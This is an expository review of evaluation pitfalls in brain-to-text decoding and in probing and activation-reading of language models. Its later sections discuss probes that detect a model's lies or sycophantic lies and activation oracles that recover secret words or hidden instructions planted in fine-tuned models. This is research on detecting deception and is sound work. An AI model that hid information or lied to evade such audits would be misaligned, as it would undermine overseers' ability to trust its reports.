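Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) describe the benchmark's baseline decoder in *MEG-XL*. They trained it on 2.5 minutes of MEG at a time. After learning from many people's recordings, it matched earlier methods with a fraction of the labelled data, for example one hour instead of 50. Mantegna and colleagues found that adding the 80-hour listener's data to its training raised accuracy for the other 32 people by about 15 percentage points, so the decoder must have learned something about these words that holds across people. This matters for patients, who can't spend 80 hours in a scanner before using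 a device.

An average over words can also hide words that the decoder never gets right. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) describes a retrained version of the MEG-XL decoder in which some words never reached the top ten, even though their scores were informative. For example, "good" might score 0.3 when the person hears it and 0.1 otherwise, while ten other words always score above 0.4. To address this, the report uses a classifier that learns how to weigh the 50 words' scores against one another. This makes better use of the signal, but the classifier can't rank words outside those 50.

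Mantegna and colleagues deliberately left free text out of their benchmark. They judged that the field could not yet provide a stable enough baseline.

### When the passage gives the word away

Studies of speech implants often report accuracy on a list of 50 words. In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) rescored an EEG decoder on lists of the same length to make their results comparable. Their single participant read about 250,000 words, one at a time, over about 51 hours. Each test included one occurrence of each of 50 common content words.

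The decoder predicted vectors from a language model. A word's vector is the same wherever it occurs at the model's input, but also reflects the preceding text in deeper layers. The decoder identified the word 5.1% of the time with input vectors, compared with 2% by chance. Accuracy rose to 33.0% with vectors from the eighth layer and a network that could also use the EEG from earlier words.

Marquardt and colleagues then replaced each prediction with the decoder's prediction for the previous word, and accuracy fell only to 27.9%.

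This is possible because the 50 candidates came from different passages. For example, if "door" came from a detective story and "ship" from a science-fiction novel, the deeper vector for "door" contains traces of the detective story. A decoder that recognises the story can then choose "door" without any information about the word itself. Only about five points of the 33.0% depended on the current word. In the first two layers, the current word contributed 7.7 points.

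The information about the passage comes mostly from the text. To check whether the decoder was merely detecting how the cap sat on a given day, Marquardt and colleagues swapped predictions between neighbouring passages. Swaps between recording sessions preserved about three quarters as much accuracy as swaps within a session. A communication device could use this information, much as a phone's keyboard uses the preceding words, but decoding it should not count as recognising the word itself.

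The LibriBrain100 benchmark is less exposed to this problem because each of its 50 words has one fixed vector. A decoder given minutes of MEG might still use the surrounding speech to predict which word is likely.

### Why these scores do not form a ranking

The implant study by Moses and colleagues (2021) is the closest match to Marquardt and colleagues' test. Its participant, who was paralysed and could not speak intelligibly, tried to say one of 50 words at a time. Mantegna and colleagues cite an accuracy of 47.1% for the study.

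| Task | Candidates | Measure | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-second clip, MEG, listening | 1,005 | Top-1 | 39.8% | 0.1% |
| Five-second clip, MEG, listening | 991 | Top-1 | 62.2% | 0.1% |
| Word, EEG, reading, fixed vectors | 50 | Top-1 | 5.1% | 2% |
| Word, EEG, reading, fixed vectors | 50 | Top-10 | 33.8% | 20% |
| Word, EEG, reading, vectors with context | 50 | Top-1 | 33.0% | 2% |
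| Word, implant, attempted speech | 50 | Top-1 | 47.1% | 2% |

The clip decoder and the implant had tasks too different to rank by multiples of chance. The clip decoder's multiple is about 17 times the implant's, but each three-second clip contains several words and a distinctive rhythm, while the implant had to identify one isolated word that nobody had played to the participant. The two scores near 33% in the EEG rows also measure very different things, since one allows ten guesses and the other benefits from the passage.

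Which of two decoders scores higher can depend on the task. Li, Chen and colleagues (*HDND*, 2026) compared their new decoder with d'Ascoli and colleagues' method on nine sets of recordings. The new decoder scored higher on word retrieval in all nine sets and on sentence retrieval in eight. Results for retrieving sound clips were mixed across the six sets in which people listened to speech.

### Feeding the decoder the right answer

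A decoder that writes free text has no list of candidates, but an evaluation can still reveal the answer to it. These decoders usually combine a network that processes the EEG with a language model that generates one word at a time, based on the EEG and the words so far. In training, researchers normally supply the true preceding words, even if the model guessed wrong. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training faster and more stable, but using it in a test gives the decoder most of the correct sentence.

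Suppose the person read "She poured the tea into a cup", and the EEG contributes nothing. With teacher forcing, the test might go like this:

| True words supplied | Model's guess | True next word |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | The | She |
| She | was | poured |
| She poured | the | the |
| She poured the | wine | tea |
| She poured the tea | into | into |
| She poured the tea into | the | a |
| She poured the tea into a | cup | cup |

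The model gets three of the seven words right (43%) using only its knowledge of English. Without teacher forcing, it would have to continue from its own first word, "The", and might write a sentence about something else. A real device would have to work without teacher forcing, because nobody would know the true words in advance.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, measured how much this had inflated published results. They used EEG recorded while people read film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and trained and tested a well-known 2022 model with all four combinations of EEG and random noise as the training and test inputs. The table shows BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of the output's words that occur in the true sentence.

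| Training input | Test input | With teacher forcing | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3% | 13.7% |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3% | 13.9% |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7% | 14.1% |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7% | 14.2% |

The model that never received EEG scored slightly higher than the one that always did. Teacher forcing nearly tripled the scores, but removing it revealed no effect of EEG. Researchers therefore need both a noise baseline and a test without teacher forcing.

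With teacher forcing, the EEG and noise versions of the model produced identical garbled sentences for a review that began "It's not a particularly good film". Without teacher forcing, the EEG version wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946," apparently because it had learned the style of Wikipedia biographies.

The same team tested two other language models. Without teacher forcing, one of them, T5, scored 16.6% with EEG and 15.5% with noise throughout. The gap might reflect a little real signal, but it shrank to half a point on a second combination of datasets. These experiments show that this family of models can reach its published scores without using any language information from EEG, though they don't rule out that EEG contains some. The text decoder in the BrainBits study also scored close to its no-signal baseline, so the problem is not limited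 to EEG.

### Sentences that come back

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, suspected that the data were the problem. A person's EEG changes from day to day with attention, fatigue and electrode position, and the usual datasets don't repeat sentences often enough for a model to learn what stays the same. Over eight days, the team had two people read short Chinese sentences and then silently recall them word by word. Each sentence came up 16 times during the last four days.

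They also changed the score. Their models predict a vector for the whole sentence, and the score is its correlation with the vector that a language model produces for the true sentence. The models don't generate text, so there is no teacher forcing. Eight models scored between 9% and 17% with EEG, and between 1% and 7% with noise.

The team takes this as evidence that turning EEG into text is feasible. But the training and test recordings, though from different sessions, included the same sentences. A model can learn the brain activity that goes with each sentence and output the matching vector. It would then be identifying sentences from a memorised list, even though the test doesn't provide one.

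The team's own checks support this interpretation. They replaced the repetitions with new sentences, keeping the total amount of EEG the same, and also scored the models on written text. The results for the best model are:

| Test | EEG | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Vector correlation, repeated sentences | 17.1% | 6.5% |
| Vector correlation, no repetitions | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| BLEU-1 for written text, repeated sentences | 16.2% | 16.0% |

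The advantage over noise almost disappears without repetitions, and even with them, the written text is no better than text produced from noise. In a separate analysis, adding training sentences that were not in the test brought no further improvement, as we'd expect if the model was recognising sentences it already knew.

The recordings do seem to contain a faint trace of the sentence. When the team compared one person's EEG from different days, their measure of similarity averaged 18.3% for the same sentence and 17.7% for different ones. They extrapolate that about 700 repetitions per sentence would raise the correlation to the level between translations of the same sentence. This could work for a fixed set of useful phrases, but it would not help someone say a new sentence, which nobody could have rehearsed 700 times.

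### Implants that spell out speech

Speech implants come much closer to open recovery. Surgeons place electrodes on or in brain areas that control speech, and the participant tries to talk. In the 2021 study by Moses and colleagues, the implant could output only 50 different words, and a language model helped choose among them based on which words tend to follow each other. The language model reduced the median word error rate on sentences from 60.5% to 25.6%.

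As Marquardt and colleagues explain, many later systems first decode phonemes (the roughly 40 speech sounds of English) and use a vocabulary only when a language model assembles the phonemes into words. Miyawaki and colleagues' work with flickering grids similarly combined many small multiple-choice answers into patterns that nobody had listed. The same phoneme decoder can therefore work with a short vocabulary or a long one. Willett and colleagues (2023) reported a word error rate of 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

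A decoder with a vocabulary of 125,000 words still chooses from a list, but the list contains nearly every word a person is likely to say, apart from some names. Those words can form about 10^51 ten-word sequences, too many for the system to have stored. Card and colleagues (2024) used a vocabulary of this size, and Mantegna and colleagues put the error rates of such systems below 5%. A language model without a brain signal could write fluent sentences, but it could not consistently match what a particular person was trying to say. In these systems, the brain signal determines most of the content, and the language model corrects errors and fills gaps.

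Another way to measure the signal's contribution is to leave out the language model. Wairagkar and colleagues (2025) converted activity in the speech areas of a paralysed man's brain directly into a synthetic voice, without selecting words from a vocabulary. Listeners who wrote down what they heard, without a list to choose from, got a little under 60% of the words right. This is worse than the best text systems, but the listeners had only the sound to work from.

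These participants were trying to speak, which produces strong signals in areas that control the mouth and throat. Silent speech is harder to decode. Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded imagined sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words with up to 74% accuracy. We can't infer from any of these results how well a cap or a scanner outside the head would do. The reading-aloud results in the Chinese speech experiment call for similar caution because they too probably depended on signals from articulation.

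### The gist from a scanner

The best-known text decoder that needs no surgery uses fMRI. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) scanned three people for about 16 hours each while they listened to stories. Blood flow changes so slowly that more than 20 words can affect a single brain image, so the decoder can't identify words one by one. A language model proposes continuations of the text, an encoding model predicts the brain activity each would evoke, and the decoder keeps those that best match the scan. This is the Bayesian method that Naselaris and colleagues used for photographs, with a language model as the prior and no fixed library of sentences.

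When a person heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." The output gets the gist but changes the speaker and almost every word. The decoder's word error rate was between 92% and 94%, compared with about 96% for text the same language model generated without the scan. The decoder also did better than this baseline on measures of meaning, but the scan contributed very little to the exact wording, since the language model supplied the grammar and most of the words.

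Tang and Huth (2025) later adapted the method to new people using only about an hour of scanning per person, in some cases while the person watched silent films. This makes the method more practical, but its output is still a paraphrase.

Horikawa (2025) applied a similar idea to videos in *Mind captioning*. Six people watched short clips in a scanner, and a linear decoder predicted, from their brain activity, the features that a language model computes from written captions. A search started without any meaningful text and repeatedly replaced words, keeping the changes that brought the text's features closer to the decoded ones. The final descriptions could be quite detailed, and the search did not use a database of captions to write them.

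However, part of the evaluation was an identification test, in which Horikawa checked whether each description matched the right video better than 99 others. It did about half the time. For videos recalled from memory, the best participants reached nearly 40%. Chance is 1%, so the descriptions clearly depend on the brain activity. But by Fano's inequality, 50% accuracy with 100 candidates demonstrates only about 2.3 bits of information, far less than a full sentence seems to convey. A description that mentioned a person falling near water might well match a video of a man jumping off a waterfall better than it matched the 99 others. The score would be the same if the description also gave the person a red coat that was not in the video.

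## When does a probe read a representation, and when does it learn the labels itself?

The candidate set for a probe of a language model's activations is a short list of labels that a researcher chose in advance. Activations lack the noise of a brain scan, so probes often score above 90%. But a probe trains on thousands of labelled examples, and some of its success may come from memorizing those labels.

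The standard example is part-of-speech tagging. The probe receives a language model's activations at one word of a sentence and chooses a tag for that word, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb", from a list of a few dozen. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that such studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued many kinds of information present in activations, but that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence.

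The activations for a word such as "table" usually reveal which word it is, so a probe can learn to label "table" a noun because it was labelled a noun in the training data. The probe would be right nearly every time, even if the language model itself made no distinction between nouns and verbs. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) estimates that, in English, knowing only the word removes about 82% of the uncertainty about its part-of-speech tag.

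### A control task with five words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorizing words. They keep the sentences, the activations and the list of tags, but assign each word a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and recalling its tag.

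For example, suppose a language has five words and three tags:

| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| cats | noun | determiner |
| cooks | noun | noun |
| eat | verb | noun |
| fish | noun or verb | determiner |

The real tag of "fish" is noun in "the cats eat the fish" and verb in "the cooks fish", but its control tag is determiner in both.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose the test text has 100 words: "the" 38 times, "cats" 10 times, "cooks" and "eat" 14 times each, and "fish" 24 times (14 as a noun and 10 as a verb). The table shows the best possible scores for three probes that use different information from the activations.

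| What the probe picks up | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the word | 90% | 100% | −10 |
| Only the part of speech | 100% | 76% | 24 |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The first probe always tags "fish" as a noun, so it gets the ten verbs wrong. The second can't distinguish one noun from another. On the control task it tags all nouns as "determiner", which is wrong for "cooks", and all verbs as "noun", which is wrong for "fish". With thousands of words for each part of speech, the second probe's control accuracy would be much lower.

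The third probe reads the grammar perfectly but has a selectivity of zero. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers. High selectivity is more informative, because a probe that is poor at learning arbitrary tags is unlikely to have got its score on the real task by memorising.

### Nearly equal accuracy, very different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, using English text labeled with a set of 45 tags. Their linear probe scores each tag with a weighted sum of the activations. Their multilayer probes add one or two hidden layers, which can combine activations in more complicated ways.

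| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

(One selectivity differs from the other columns by 0.1 because of rounding.)

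Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised its real accuracy by 0.1 points and its control accuracy by almost 22 points. Shrinking that layer to 10 units removed more than half of the increase in control accuracy and lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, but it didn't help here. With one hidden layer, it slightly reduced selectivity, from 4.5 to 4.1.

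The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, so the first seemed to represent parts of speech better. The probe scored 96.3% even on ELMo's word vectors passed through layers with random weights. But selectivity was 20.6 for the random layers, 26.0 for the first trained layer and 31.4 for the second. The probe was worst at identifying words from the second layer, yet tagged them almost as well, so it probably relied more on information the model had computed from context.

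### Should a probe be allowed to memorise?

Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by selectivity. They see probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a word's activations *R* and its tag *T*. Any probe gives a lower bound:

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*q(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag without the activations, and *H*q(*T* | *R*) is the probe's average surprisal at the correct tag, both in bits. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the tag. A more accurate probe has lower surprisal and gives a tighter bound, so a researcher who weakens a probe to make it selective will underestimate the information. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

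They also point out that the best possible "probe" for a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. They ask, "But why should we punish memorization?", since learning a language involves memorising many words.

Their argument is sound if the question is how much information the activations contain, but they also prove that this question has a trivial answer. If every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them and analyse its grammar from scratch, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same should hold for a network with random weights, if its activations also differ between sentences. A perfect probe would then score the same on a trained network, an untrained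 one and the plain text, so its score would not show anything about what the model had learned.

Researchers usually want to know how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable goal and call for a rigorous definition of it, but don't offer one. Ease of extraction mattered in their own experiments, which compared BERT, a language model whose activations reflect context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about the tag, but the probes recovered more from BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, they recovered 0.13 bits less from BERT because a probe with limited training data could not extract all the information.

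Comparing BERT with fastText or with the bare word is a useful control because it shows how much the activations add to what the word alone reveals about its real tag, without penalising memorisation. In English, BERT added 0.41 bits of information beyond the bare word and 0.16 bits beyond fastText, out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits.

### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that trains no separate classifier. Instead, it trains a set of vectors placed before the text to prompt GPT-2 to output the tag. They then repeated the tests on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

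| Method | Trained GPT-2: real | Trained GPT-2: control | Random GPT-2: real | Random GPT-2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three (19.8, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe), so it seems the most prone to memorising. But on the random model, it scores barely above the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag, so by that test it learns the least on its own.

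The two tests give different results because control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. The multilayer probe had the same design in both cases, but its control accuracy fell from 70% to 46% when the network's weights were random. GPT-2 never learned the random tags, but its training evidently made words easier to tell apart.

This is a good reason not to rank probing methods by selectivity. It is a weaker objection to Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers, in which they used one type of probe throughout and took differences in control accuracy as a sign of how easily the probe could identify words from each layer. The test with random weights also has a weakness. Prompting relies on the model's own layers to produce the answer, so randomising them may make the method perform badly whether or not it tends to memorise.

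### When random labels are easier than real ones

Selectivity can also be negative for a probe that is learning something real. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 19 checkpoints (versions saved at successive stages of training) of two small Pythia language models. Two of their tasks used grammatical links between words. In "the cats eat the fish", for example, "cats" depends on "eat". One task was to predict how far a word is from the word it depends on, and the other was to predict how many links separate a word from the top of the sentence's structure. For both tasks, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint in both models.

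Wang and colleagues explain that selectivity was negative only because the control task was easier. A linear probe can readily identify the word "cats" and recall its random label, but the word's real label depends on the sentence, since "cats" may be one word away from its verb or six. Selectivity on both real tasks still rose steadily as the models trained, while the control scores barely changed, so the probes were getting better at the real tasks.

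Another of their experiments used a lookup table as a baseline on the real labels. The probe predicted whether a verb would be singular or plural from the activations at the word just before it. It reached about 93% accuracy, while always guessing the more common answer scored 66.9%. But a table that stored the usual answer for each preceding word scored 84.7%, probably because every sentence had a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet hang", so a singular word before the verb was often a clue that the verb was plural. The probe's 8-point lead over the table is better evidence of grammar in the activations than its 26-point lead over guessing.

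### Counting bits instead of mistakes

Voita and Titov proposed evaluating probes by description length in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Unlike accuracy, which measures only how well a probe performs at the end of training, description length also reflects how large a probe or how much training data was needed to reach that performance.

Suppose we want to send the tags of a long text to a colleague who already has the activations. We divide the text into blocks and send the first block's tags without a probe. With 45 possible tags, each costs log2 45, or 5.5 bits. We and our colleague then train identical probes on that block and use them to predict the tags in the next one. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9, sending it costs only −log2 0.9, or 0.15 bits. If it gives the correct tag a probability of 0.01, sending it costs 6.6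 bits. After each block, we both retrain on all the tags so far. With *K* possible tags and *n*₁ words in the first block, the total is

*L* = *n*₁·log2 *K* − Σ log2 *p*(correct tag)

where the sum runs over all the later words. If the tags are easy to learn from the activations, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the message is short. If it has to learn the tags one word at a time, the message is long, even if the probe eventually makes no mistakes.

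Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's vector is the same in every sentence. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so its selectivity was −2.6. But sending about 950,000 real tags took 173 kilobits and sending the random ones took 302, compared with about 5,100 without a probe. The probe made more mistakes on the real tags because a word like "fish" has the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb. It still learned the real tags from much less data, probably because similar words have similar vectors, so a probe trained on some nouns can predict that others are nouns too.

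In *mdl probes*, a summary of the work, Voita (2020) writes that description length captures both a probe's quality and the effort needed to achieve it. This is close to the ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues wanted researchers to define. Description length still depends on the probe's design and the amount of data, so a figure such as 173 kilobits means little unless it is compared with, for example, the figure for random tags or another layer.

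### Testing on words the probe has never seen

A more direct way to prevent memorisation is to split the data by word, so that no test word appears in training. This resembles testing a brain decoder on held-out classes, except that the test labels do appear in training.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used such a split to study why language models are bad at counting letters. They trained a separate linear probe for each letter. The probe for "p" received the activations at the end of a word such as "apple" and classified the word by how many times "p" occurs in it. Across models from three families, the probes scored above 80% at most layers on words they had not been trained on.

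Datta and colleagues argue that control tasks are unsuitable here. A probe that had memorised the count for every training word would have no stored answer for a test word, so the split already rules out what a control task is meant to detect. This seems right for whole words, but models often break words into pieces, and different words can share a piece. If the last piece of a training word is "ing", a probe can learn that such words contain at least one "g" and apply this to new words. It might also use word length, since longer words tend to have more of any letter.

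The test on individual pieces deals with the first concern, because no piece appeared in both training and test data and the probes for one of the models still scored above 90% in its early layers. A baseline that guesses the count from the length of the word or piece would help with the second concern.

Control tasks aren't useful with this split, because a control probe can't learn random values for items it has never seen. In another group of tasks, Wang and colleagues trained probes to predict statistics such as how common a word or word pair is, and tested them only on words or pairs absent from training. The control probe's *R*², which would be zero if it always guessed the average, was below zero throughout. Selectivity, the real probe's score minus the control's, was therefore higher than the real probe's own score and no longer measured memorisation.

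### Leaving out a whole dataset

A probe can also learn to recognise where a text came from. Suppose researchers combine ten datasets to build a detector of malicious prompts, and five contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. If they split the texts at random, each dataset will appear in both the training and test data. A probe that recognises each dataset's style could then score 100% without detecting malice.

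*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) addresses this by training malicious-prompt classifiers on all datasets but one and testing them on the one left out. Its audit found that texts from the same dataset resembled one another more than texts from different datasets, in both wording and activations, which supports the concern. It also found exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) applied the same procedure to 29 datasets and several types of probe. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across random splits. When the probes were tested on a new dataset, the standard deviation was 25 to 30 points, and the choice of dataset mattered more than the type of probe. Part of this spread comes from the design, since the smallest dataset had only 25 texts and only seven of the 29 contained both classes. Even so, a researcher who ran only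 the random splits would have been far too confident in the probes.

Truth probes, which predict from a statement's activations whether it is true, show a similar problem. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe on each of several datasets and found that each generally failed on the other datasets, though probes transferred well between some pairs.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found an especially clear failure in probes trained on simple facts. It reports AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Chance is 0.5 because the score compares two statements at a time. From the fourth layer onward, the probes were nearly perfect on facts of the same kind. On statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they scored the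 false statement higher in almost every pair.

We would expect this failure from a probe that had learned which things go together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" pair the same two things, but only the first is true. Training on only positive statements can't distinguish such a probe from one that detects truth. Probes on the middle layers did work on negated statements, so the failure also depended on the layer.

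Other results are more encouraging. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on medical statements scored an average of 0.82 on statements about the locations of cities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That average uses the best layer for each model, so it is somewhat inflated. Probes trained on word definitions, which cover many subjects, transferred better than probes trained on city locations. Varied training data also helped picture decoders handle new categories, so it may be a fairly general way to improve transfer.

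A failure to transfer also doesn't prove that a model has no general representation of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for five kinds of truth worked well on one another's data but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all these domains together did well on each. So there is a direction in the activations that covers all the domains, but a probe trained on only one may not find it. Because the joint probe was trained on every domain, its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie.

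Holding out topics may not be enough either. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to separate a small model's lies from its honest answers, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about the other two subjects. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned that template. As a stricter test, it suggests training the probe on one format of deception and testing it on another.

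### What else the activations contain, and whether the model uses it

These controls help to show whether a probe has learned something general about its labels, but they don't show that anything beyond those labels is recoverable. A perfect tagger in Pimentel and colleagues' English experiment would show that 3.61 bits of information per word are recoverable. The tag sequence "determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun" describes "the cats eat the fish", "the cooks eat the fish" and many other sentences, so nobody could use the tagger's output to choose between them, however high its selectivity.

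The control task is better evidence that the activations hold further content. Hewitt and Liang's probe had to tell a great many words apart to get 92.8% of random tags right. If researchers repeated the control with several independent sets of random tags, the combined tags would identify most words in the vocabulary. The high control accuracy makes the tagging result hard to interpret, but it also suggests that much of the text could be recovered from the activations. This matters for activation readers that describe activations in words.

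None of these controls shows that the model uses the information either. In the letter-counting study, the probes scored above 80%, but the models' own accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among one, two and three. Datta and colleagues trace much of this poor performance to the last layers, which lower the probability of the correct count. One of the models answered "1" almost regardless of the word. The probes and models were scored on somewhat different test sets, but the gap is large, and the probes could read the correct count even when the model gave a wrong answer.

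Information can also become readable long before it affects behaviour. In the smaller Pythia model, the probe for singular and plural verbs improved fastest around training step 300. The model's preference for sentences with the right verb form improved fastest around step 1,400. A probe at step 500 would have found a good deal of information about the verb that the model was not yet using much.

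Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to test whether the model uses the information a probe finds in them. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who used a probe to find the directions in the activations that carry a property, removed those directions, and measured how much the model's performance changed. If the model performs just as well without them, it was probably not relying on that information.

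## Do written explanations of a model's activations recover their content?

A probe can only choose among the labels its designer gave it. An activation reader is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words, so its output can be any sentence. Researchers still decide what to ask and which answers count as correct, and the whole test may have only two or twenty correct answers, even though the free-form output looks much more like reconstruction than identification. An activation reader also has a strong generative prior, so it can write a fluent, plausible sentence from very little information, just as a diffusion model can draw a complete giraffe from one decoded word.

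### How activation readers work

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training. Suppose a model has processed the name "Eiffel Tower". A researcher copies the activations at the last word and pastes them over a placeholder in a new prompt that asks for the name of a city. If the model outputs "Paris", the answer may have come from the activations, the model's own knowledge, or both.

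Language models don't normally receive activations this way, so Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained one to read them. Their LatentQA task, also from 2024, uses conversations in which an instruction shapes the assistant's behaviour, such as by telling it to talk like a pirate. A copy of the model then learned to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. About 64,000 came from LatentQA and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the other 600,000, the oracle had to write the tokens (words or pieces of words) that came just before or after the activations. The activations enter the oracle through a simple formula:

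*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *v* is an activation from the model under study, *h* is the oracle's activation at a placeholder in its prompt, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so the oracle receives the direction of *v* but not its length. The oracle then answers the question in ordinary text.

### How many answers were possible?

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles mostly on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hold a piece of information. In most tests, that information did not appear in the text the model was processing, so the oracle could not copy it. The table shows how many different answers could be correct.

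| What the oracle had to find | Possible correct answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's gender | 2 | 97% |
| The topic of harmful fine-tuning | 3 | 2 out of 5 on a grading scale |
| A secret word | 20 | 21% (best earlier interpretability method: 4%) |
| A favourite food, sport and so on for 100 invented people | Perhaps 20 to 30 per question | About 14% for open models, 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 |
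| A hidden instruction, word for word | Open | 59% (best earlier interpretability method: 52%) |

The gender prompt told the oracle to answer only "Male" or "Female", so each answer could convey at most one bit. A score of 2 on the fine-tuning test also required little information, though that test looks far more open. The oracle described the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and an AI agent turned ten such descriptions into a hypothesis. The hypothesis needed only roughly the right topic to score 2. The models had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, and sorting them into these three groups takes 1.6 bits.

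The invented people are a stricter test, because the prompt contained only a name and the team had shuffled the facts so that a person's name gave no clue to them. Often three to five people shared the same food or sport, so guessing a typical value would be right about 4% of the time. An untrained model scored about 5%. The open-model oracles scored 14%, which therefore seems to be a real but weak signal.

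The oracle had to name the secret word without a list of candidates, so its 21% accuracy is more impressive than the same score on a choice among 20 words. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how much a list improves accuracy. They asked four oracles for the secret word in free text, and accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%. They then calculated how likely each oracle was to answer with each of the 20 words and took the most likely word as its answer. This raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for one.

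The oracle, the activations and the question were the same in both conditions. Torrielli and colleagues think that generic words compete with the secret one in free text. Suppose an oracle gives 30% probability to "secret", 10% to "gold" and 2% to "moon". In free text it will probably answer "secret", which is wrong, but with the list it answers "gold".

The free-text score understated what the oracle could extract from the activations, which clearly pointed to "gold" over the other 19 words. But the list also excluded a wrong answer that the oracle had not ruled out itself. An auditor who suspects one of 20 known secrets can therefore use the higher score, while one who has no idea what a model is hiding has no such list and should expect the lower score.

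### Explaining why a model backtracks

Reasoning models often write a step, then write "Wait" and revise it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests whether the released oracles for Qwen3, a family of open models, can identify why the model revised the step. The researchers collected arithmetic solutions by the 32-billion-parameter version and selected places where it backtracked for no reason that was obvious from the preceding text. When they asked an oracle an open-ended question about the reason, about 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300 places.

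The team also wrote a multiple-choice version with four options per question. The oracle scored 66%, and a language model that was given only the few tokens at the turning point, such as "Wait", scored 47%. The test had only 15 questions, so the oracle got ten right and the text-only model got seven.

Someone guessing among four options would get ten or more right less than once in a thousand attempts, so the oracle did better than chance. Its lead over the text-only model is much less certain. In the best case for the oracle, it got the same seven questions right as the text-only model, plus three more. If the two were equally good, the oracle would still be the one that was right on all three of those questions one time in eight. If the oracle got five questions right that the text-only model missed, and missed two that the text-only model got right, two equally good models would produce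 a result at least that favourable to the oracle more than one time in five. The oracle's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%.

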